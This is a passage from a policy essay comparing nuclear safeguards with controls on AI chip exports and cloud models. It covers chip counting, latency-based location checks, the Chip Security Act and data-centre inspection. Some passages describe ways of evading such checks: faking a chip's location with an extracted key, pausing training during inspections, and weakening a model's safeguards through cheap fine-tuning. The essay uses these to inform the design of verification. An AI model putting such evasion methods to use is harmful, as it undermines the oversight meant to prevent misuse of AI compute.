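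In its advice to the Commerce Department on promoting AI exports, IFP recommends that the government include, and ideally prioritise, cloud services run by American companies, especially for countries that are not close allies. The operator can check customers' identities, keep basic records of usage and revoke access. IFP warns that selling chips directly means losing visibility and control once they cross the border.

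A cloud supplier's cutoff can also take effect much faster than a fuel supplier's. The Tehran reactor ran for years on its remaining fuel after the American cutoff, but Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in one evening in June 2026. They had no reserve to use, although Anthropic kept its other models running.

A cloud cutoff hurts the buyer at once, whereas a nuclear fuel cutoff leaves time for talks while the buyer uses up its stock. That speed makes the threat of a cloud cutoff more believable but also more alarming. AI customers can also leave more easily, since a business can often switch to another model within weeks, while a reactor needs fuel made to its design, which only a few companies make.

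The June order gave other governments a reason to prepare for losing access to American AI. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the order applied to Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy as well as to rivals, and that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies instead. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Euronews, 2026) described the reaction as a "wake-up call". *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports that European and Canadian leaders worry that arbitrary American rules could cut off their projects. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but a government that has paid for an alternative will probably keep it.

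The United States could reduce this fear by limiting its power to cut service. An agreement could list the grounds for a cutoff and promise, for example, 90 days' notice except in an emergency. The grace period in the 1978 nuclear law served a similar purpose, though India's experience with it shows that the details matter.

IFP also suggests reassuring buyers by placing data centres in their own countries and by using confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. But a host government can seize a local data centre, and the better confidential computing hides a customer's data, the less the operator can learn about misuse. In the Gulf, local data centres have also been within range of Iranian missiles, and Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March.

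### Dependence from the buyer's side

IFP lists "long-term dependence on American infrastructure" as one of the advantages of cloud exports. It also warns that most countries want American technology without depending on the United States, and that states such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reasons to hedge between the United States and China. These points are hard to reconcile, because the dependence that gives the supplier leverage is what the buyer wants to avoid.

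*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, presents the view of a buyer country that was under American nuclear sanctions for decades. It argues that Atoms for Peace "leased" expertise rather than sharing it, and that the United States kept the right to end the lease. It also argues that a university or health service cannot plan around rules that one Commerce Department memo can change. The essay contrasts this with China's offer. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

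The complaint about unpredictability is fair, although Pakistan is an awkward example because it built a bomb with help from American-trained scientists, and some of the sanctions were a response to real conduct. The complaint applies more strongly to AI than to nuclear energy. NPT members have a recognised right to civil nuclear technology in return for their promises, whereas a country that accepts American terms on chips receives only the chips covered by that licence and has no claim to later ones.

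Importers also start from a weaker position. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. A club of supplier countries could make this division permanent, and Hatz notes that people have criticized the nuclear system for the same reason. Belfield acknowledges the problem and answers that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least give excluded countries a way in. That is better than a flat refusal, though the suppliers would still set the conditions for entry.

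### Downloadable models and Chinese suppliers

All these terms depend on the buyer needing something that only the United States and its allies can provide. But anyone can download a capable model and run it without asking the developer. By 2025 the main website for sharing such models hosted more than two million, and free software lets people run compressed versions on an ordinary computer. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to places where nobody monitors them.

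Someone who downloads a model has the finished product, which has no close parallel in nuclear history. Pakistan had stolen centrifuge designs but still needed Chinese help.

This greatly weakens conditions on access to any model that is only slightly better than the free ones. Conditions make sense for the few models that are well ahead, and only until a downloadable model catches up. Keeping the weights at home doesn't give complete protection either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by training it on ten examples through the developer's own paid service, for less than 20 cents. A supplier that lets customers adapt its models therefore has to check what the customers do with them.

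Chips give the supplier more lasting leverage. Even a free model needs hardware to run, and a country needs a lot of it to serve millions of people or train its own model. Chinese companies cannot yet supply much of this hardware. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, calculates that the January 2026 terms would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. On those figures, China has little to spare for export.

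The same figures show how the United States could give away its leverage. If China bought all 900,000, its cloud companies could rent capacity to customers that Washington had turned down. O'Keefe also notes that China is trying to build an independent chip industry, and every cutoff gives it and its potential customers another reason to invest.

The nuclear suppliers dealt with competition by agreeing on common terms, and the Soviet Union was in their group from the start. Belfield thinks an agreement among American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because China is angry about the export controls and the United States fears espionage. Such a group could control the best chips for some years, since its members make nearly all of them. But once China had chips to sell, the group could not stop it from offering easier terms, as France did when it took over the fuel supply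 for Tarapur.

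## Checking compliance: counting plutonium and counting chips

An exporter can enforce limits on resale or use only if it can find out when a buyer breaks them. For plutonium, inspectors start by measuring how much a plant holds. Chips are much easier to count than plutonium is to measure, but inspectors who count them correctly still learn little about what their owner is computing, and nobody can count the copies of a model's weights.

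### How inspectors account for plutonium

Material accounting resembles stocktaking in a shop. The operator takes the amount in the plant at the last inventory, adds what has arrived since and subtracts what has left. The result is the declared or "book" inventory, which is what the plant should contain. The operator then measures what is actually there, and inspectors check the records and repeat some of the measurements. The gap between the two figures is the material unaccounted for:

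*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured stock*

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, separates 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 570 kg, 30 kg is unaccounted for, or nearly four significant quantities.

A reprocessing plant's accounts can be short by 30 kg of plutonium without any theft or bookkeeping mistake, because every figure in them is a measurement. Operators can only estimate how much plutonium is in used fuel until they dissolve it. The plutonium then moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid, and some of it sticks to the equipment. If the plant's measurements have an overall error of 1 percent, the uncertainty on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, which is well above the missing 30 kg.

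Inspectors also have to avoid accusing honest operators. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is 80 kg, inspectors who want false alarms in only 5 percent of years have to ignore any gap below about 130 kg. A diversion would then have to reach about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it from the accounts alone.

Balancing the accounts every month makes the sudden loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium easier to notice, because a 1 percent error in a month's output of about 667 kg is less than 7 kg. But a thief could still take 2 kg a month, which comes to three significant quantities a year. If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel out and leave an uncertainty of about 23 kg over the year. If one instrument always reads 1 percent low, the errors add up to 80 kg again.

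The IAEA therefore adds methods that do not depend on precise weights. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras record whether anyone moved a cask between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory, which can identify microscopic particles. A particle of uranium enriched to 60 percent in a plant declared to enrich only to 5 percent is evidence of undeclared work, even if the accounts balance.

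None of this helps much at sites the inspectors don't know about. To find them, as Baker explains, the agency relies partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence services, which have spies and satellites.

### What a count of chips can show

Chips can be counted one by one, and each can carry a unique identifier. An inspector who finds 9,999 chips in a data centre that should have 10,000 knows that exactly one is missing.

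Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If the owner has removed 1 percent of the chips, a random check of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, whether the data centre has 10,000 chips or 100,000. The inspectors would need to confirm the identity of each chip they check electronically, since an owner can copy a label or fill a server with dummy parts. Careful work can solve these ordinary security problems, whereas some error in measuring plutonium remains at a reprocessing plant however careful the inspectors are.

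An inspector learns less from counting chips than from counting plutonium. Plutonium that is still in its sealed store is not in a bomb, so an inspector who confirms its location knows most of what they need to know. Chips can stay where they should be while their owner breaks the other terms of the agreement. The same 10,000 chips could forecast the weather in the morning and train a model for cyberattacks in the afternoon, and their user may be in a different country from the chips.

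### How much hardware is 12 million TPP?

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from China and certain other countries. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip first sold in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800. It takes 760 of them to pass the threshold:

*760 × 15,800 = 12,008,000*

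These chips would fill about 95 standard servers, weigh roughly 12 tonnes and cost $19 million at $25,000 each. Each H100 uses up to 700 watts, so all of them would need about one megawatt if that figure is doubled to allow for cooling and other equipment. That is a thousandth of the power of the first phase of the Abu Dhabi AI campus. The 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 would be 46 times the threshold even if they were only as fast as H100s, and they are much faster.

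BIS also set the threshold low compared with what it takes to train a leading model, so it covers companies well behind the frontier. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a day. They would need just over a year to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level above which, as Gomes notes, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. They would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in a former US executive order. In about five months, though, they could match the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts that training at an estimated 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

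Other proposals set very different limits. The Diffusion Rule's licence exception for about 1,700 H100s a year was meant for amounts that did not "present significant national security risks", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Scher and colleagues, who want to halt progress towards superintelligence, would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The three limits cover different things (annual imports, services to particular customers and any group of chips), but a hundredfold range still suggests that AI has nothing yet like the significant quantity, which inspectors and governments have used for decades.

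### Locating chips

Chip smuggling is no longer in serious dispute. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). By then, according to Gomes, the US Justice Department had broken up a network that falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in under a year. At $25,000 a chip, that would be 6,400 chips, more than eight times the November threshold.

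One way to find a diverted chip is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs an answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds to reply. Its owner could make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem closer.

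Data takes indirect routes through real networks, so the method will make some chips appear too far away even when they are where they should be. Inspectors also need servers near a border to tell which side a chip is on. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location by putting the key in another device near the server. The method cannot locate a chip that never goes online, although the lack of a response would at least give inspectors a reason to visit.

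Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) says engineers have demonstrated these checks on H100s. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* says Google reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres and protect them from theft. But a smuggler would try to defeat the tracking, which Google has no reason to do.

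The chip industry has given mixed messages about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and a sponsor of the requirements, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia does market a form of tracking through Fleet Intelligence, a tool announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across sites and could show which country the chips are in. The company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

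The association is probably right that nobody has tried location checks on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners don't cooperate. That is a good reason to expect errors at first, but not to doubt that the basic method works.

### What Congress may require

The requirements that Foster supports come from the Chip Security Act. A version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill shows how they would work. Under Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad. It could choose among several kinds:

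- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- statements from an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks like those described above
- any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could also keep a register of each chip's location and current user. This would improve on US records of HEU exports, which often listed only the first country a shipment reached. The register would be incomplete at first, because the requirement would apply to a chip already abroad only when someone moved or resold it.

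The text also protects the industry. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much. Most importantly, the mechanisms are meant to show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden place, so they would not detect a forbidden customer using a chip in Malaysia.

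House Republicans released the final defence bill on 8 December. It would require businesses to track their chips and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The House could vote on the bill that week, but as of 8 December no American law required a chip to report its location.

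The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend only about $12 million through 2031 on an earlier version of the act, roughly the price of 480 H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources for catching smugglers as "extremely constrained". Automatic checks would help such an agency more than a requirement to send out inspectors.

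### Inspecting data centres and their workloads

Officials could count chips on site with little new technology, but they would need the right to enter. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department require audits as a condition of export, though it would not create a body of inspectors.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that Rehman says is not deeply researched, criticises the bill for calling these audits "periodic". Rehman points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating objects first, which is why nuclear inspections can come at random or at short notice. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but Commerce could still choose random dates. Surprise also matters less for counting chips than for checking how they are used. An owner with notice would struggle to replace 760 missing chips that have registered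 identities, but could easily pause a forbidden training run during the inspection.

Data-centre owners worry that inspectors would see customers' secrets or reveal where the equipment is. Iran makes a similar complaint about nuclear inspections, and the Gulf's data centres have already come within range of missiles. But Baker thinks these concerns can be overcome, because nearly all states have disclosed their civil nuclear sites, and the United States and Soviet Union even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker roughly calculated in 2023 that inspecting the largest AI development would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less, although there are many more chips now.

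Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre's operator can see who rents its chips, how many and for how long, and can measure electricity use and network traffic without reading the customer's data. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Serving a finished model to the public uses more power in the daytime. But training has become harder to distinguish from serving, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems and learn from the results, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

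The November rule already depends on such distinctions, because applying its exemption for recommendation systems means telling those systems apart from other work on the same chips. A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction, so a customer who lies convincingly about its workload could still get the chips.

Linked data centres count together towards the threshold, so Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An inspector would then have to verify the separation by examining how the network is set up, which an operator can change in minutes after the inspector leaves. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the firm expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be among the main issues.

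### Verification built into the chips

Researchers hope that chips could eventually supply some of this evidence. Baker builds on a proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, in which chips occasionally store a short fingerprint of the weights they are training. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and check that the fingerprints match the training record the developer gave them, so they would not have to watch the training as it happened. To hide a large training run, a developer would have to keep every chip used in it out of the sample.

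Other proposals would limit computing as well as record it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe chips that stop after a set number of operations, need a new licence to continue, or work only in a fixed group so that the owner can't build a larger cluster. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that change the hardware, are not ready to use. Scher and colleagues likewise expect that inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop reliable tamper-resistant mechanisms.

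Congress has moved away from the more forceful versions. In 2025 Foster planned to make regulators write rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The 2026 text explicitly does not require a kill switch. New hardware would also take years to have much effect, because the chips already in use would not have it.

### Which nuclear lessons the differences weaken

| | Plutonium or HEU | AI chips | Model weights |
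|---|---|---|---|
| **Amount that matters** | 8 kg of plutonium, about the size of a grapefruit | Hundreds or thousands, weighing tonnes with their servers | One copy, which can fit on a portable drive |
| **Counting** | By measurement, with some error | Exact | Impossible once someone has made a secret copy |
| **Making more** | Needs a reactor and reprocessing, or an enrichment plant | Needs one of a few advanced factories | Needs only storage space |
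| **Useful life** | Thousands of years or more | Several years at the frontier | No physical limit, but newer models overtake them |
| **Signs of misuse** | Particles, broken seals, missing material | Unusual power use or network traffic, often ambiguous | Possibly none |

An inventory can reveal a theft of plutonium because less remains, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the owner still has the originals. Security staff have to monitor outgoing data instead, much as nuclear plants use cameras to monitor exits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a thief could send out in a little over two hours at a billion bits per second. Limiting outgoing data to a hundredth of that speed would stretch the transfer to about nine days, giving staff longer to notice. If they don't notice, no programme like the one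 that recovered highly enriched uranium can bring the copy back.

An exporter does not have to track chips for as long as nuclear fuel, because chips become obsolete. The last American fuel left Venezuela decades after the reactor there had closed, and it was still worth removing. A ten-year-old AI chip will be of little use for training a leading model, so an exporter could eventually drop it from its register. But computing power also keeps getting cheaper, and Gomes cites estimates that hardware costs fall by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the computing in the November threshold would cost about $3 million in five years instead of $19 million, and many more buyers could afford it.

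If inspectors find an undeclared enrichment plant, its owner has broken the safeguards agreement whatever the plant was for. An undeclared data centre is weaker evidence of wrongdoing because most uses of AI are harmless, and the site probably belongs to a bank or a video service. A rule could require owners to declare the very largest sites, and a gigawatt of electricity use is hard to hide. But a one-megawatt cluster, enough to pass the November threshold, could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

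Better algorithms weaken the lesson that governments can agree on what quantity is dangerous and keep to that figure. The physics of plutonium is the same as in 1957, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, three years from now 95 chips could do what takes 760 today. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly lower the limit, using tests of how capable a model developers can train with a given amount of computing. Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research itself, and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. That would be much more intrusive than the Additional Protocol, under which countries only have to declare their fuel-cycle research. Relying on people has some precedent, though, since an informant exposed Taiwan's last plutonium project after years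 of technical visits.

Remote access is the main difference that helps the supplier. The nuclear lesson that control fades after delivery applies much less to a rented model, because the supplier keeps the model and can read its own records of how customers use it. But this makes the supplier the inspector, and a foreign ministry or hospital that rents an American model has no equivalent of the IAEA to confirm that the supplier is checking only for misuse and not reading the customer's secrets.
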